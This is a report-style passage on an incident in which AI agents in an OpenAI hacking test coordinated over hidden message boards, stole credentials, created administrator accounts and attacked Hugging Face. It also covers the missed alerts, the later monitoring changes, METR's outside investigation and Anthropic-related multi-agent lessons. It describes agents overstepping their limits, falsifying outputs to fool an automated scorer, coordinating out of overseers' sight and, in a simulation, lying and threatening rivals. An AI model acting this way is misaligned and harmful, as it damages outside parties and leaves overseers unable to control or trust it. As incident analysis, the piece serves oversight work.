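The on-call staff knew about the message board on 27 June. But according to OpenAI, in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or how much the communication mattered. The responders therefore treated the takeover as a security flaw and closed the gap the agents had used. The tests resumed two days after the investigation began, with nothing to stop agents from leaving messages another way.

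The June decision was harder than it looks now. Network scanning is expected during a hacking test, so the staff could explain the alert away, much as SOE explained away missing security checks. They also did not know that the agents would later attack another company. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

Information also travelled much faster among the agents than among the people supervising them. News of the main message board reached 53 agents in three hours. When the responders opened their investigation on 5 July, about 40 days after the internal team had seen the earlier board, the leaders had still not learned of its importance.

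OpenAI learned that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face a week after the attack ended. The alert on 19 July concerned a separate intrusion into OpenAI's systems, in which agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for one of its security monitoring tools. Some agents in a new test run had regained control of the shared service using material earlier agents had left there.

On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already discovered the theft of two of the credentials. OpenAI disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and blocked the hacking test from running. It announced its role the next day. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research prototype.

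### OpenAI's safeguards and later changes

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test because it wanted to measure what the models could do. It says the filters it uses for customers would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe. In preliminary experiments, adding the standard instructions and software from its coding product cut the rate of attacks on outside infrastructure by more than 99 per cent. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run that OpenAI checked.

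These claims are plausible, and METR thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, although it did not test this. But the claims mainly concern OpenAI's products, whereas the incident happened in testing, and the habits behind it developed in training. A filter that blocks hacking can't stay on during a test of hacking ability. Flagging an action helps only if somebody then stops it, and the alert of 27 June did not lead anyone to do so.

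OpenAI's plans for its research systems address this more directly. It is extending automated monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and testing, and aims to notify staff of worrying behaviour within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts will reach someone at any hour. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity, whereas on 27 June the run continued unless somebody found a reason to stop it.

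OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Detecting a past incident is easier than detecting a new one, because the company already knows what to look for. OpenAI is also clarifying who can order a pause, and including unauthorised coordination between agents among the reasons for raising an alarm. It will put two independent barriers around risky test runs, so that one failure does not connect the agents to the outside.

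### What the outside investigators could check

The three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. If each had been only one million tokens long, a person reading 300 tokens a minute would have needed about 36 working years to read them all.

They therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. It produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and made serious mistakes. It missed a large amount of data for one chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. When an agent disguised a harmful change to Hugging Face's code as a routine one, the model's account did not make clear that the change was malicious. METR thinks the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had lied. The figures for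 motives and refusals depend heavily on this analysis, so they are rougher than the counts of messages.

OpenAI also limited the investigation to seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. It excluded how well its safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went and how OpenAI itself had investigated the incident. It could remove any non-public information from the final text, though METR says that it removed nothing important beyond what the report identifies. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. METR stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future and that this affected some drafting decisions.

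Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that the outside investigators' evidence covers a narrow range of dates and that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it gave the agents. METR reports that the instructions clearly restricted agents to the specified weakness, so the full prompt would probably not excuse the attack. The dates matter more, because nearly all of the outside evidence begins on 7 July, which leaves OpenAI's own account as the main source for the missed warnings in May and June. More may come out, because Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company and other states have asked it to keep its documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

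The two reports also differ about the altered records. METR found false outputs in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it received, all apparently small tests. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed to alter records had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both found that the agents were mainly trying to deceive the automated scorer and seldom thought about hiding from people.

### The Cooperative AI Foundation's lessons

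In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) draws four lessons for the Cooperative AI Foundation, where he is research strategist. His essay appeared on the same day as the two reports and does not use them, so their findings partly test his argument.

His first lesson is that a group can be dangerous even if each member seems safe. In 2025, for example, hackers got past Anthropic's monitoring by splitting a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and giving them to separate Claude agents. He thinks the agents at OpenAI encouraged each other to continue, but the ones that found the board were probably misbehaving already. The outside investigation supports the second point, since most of them found the board while trying to cheat.

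Anderson also warns that correlated failures among copies of a model can be dangerous even if no copy has a lasting harmful goal, so he wants monitors to run on a different model from the agents they watch, preferably one from a different family. This can be hard in practice. The outside investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, which some of the agents also ran on, though only about 5 per cent of the group.

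Third, he predicts that rogue groups will tend towards ambitious goals, because an agent with a big goal needs more help and has more reason to recruit. He admits that the evidence from OpenAI is mixed. The agents kept to the modest goal of passing their test, but their methods escalated from asking for a file to taking over another company's servers.

The fourth lesson concerns training. Developers want agents to cooperate when asked, without joining whatever group they meet. Training them to resist other agents can cause other problems. Anderson reports that when Anthropic tried this, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in a business simulation. OpenAI now plans to train its agents to better resist messages from unverified sources.

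During AISI's cybersecurity tests, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated without permission with agents in other test runs, using public code repositories. Anderson would be less worried if such coordination came mainly from training models to work as subagents than if models had learned it as a general way to succeed at hard tasks.
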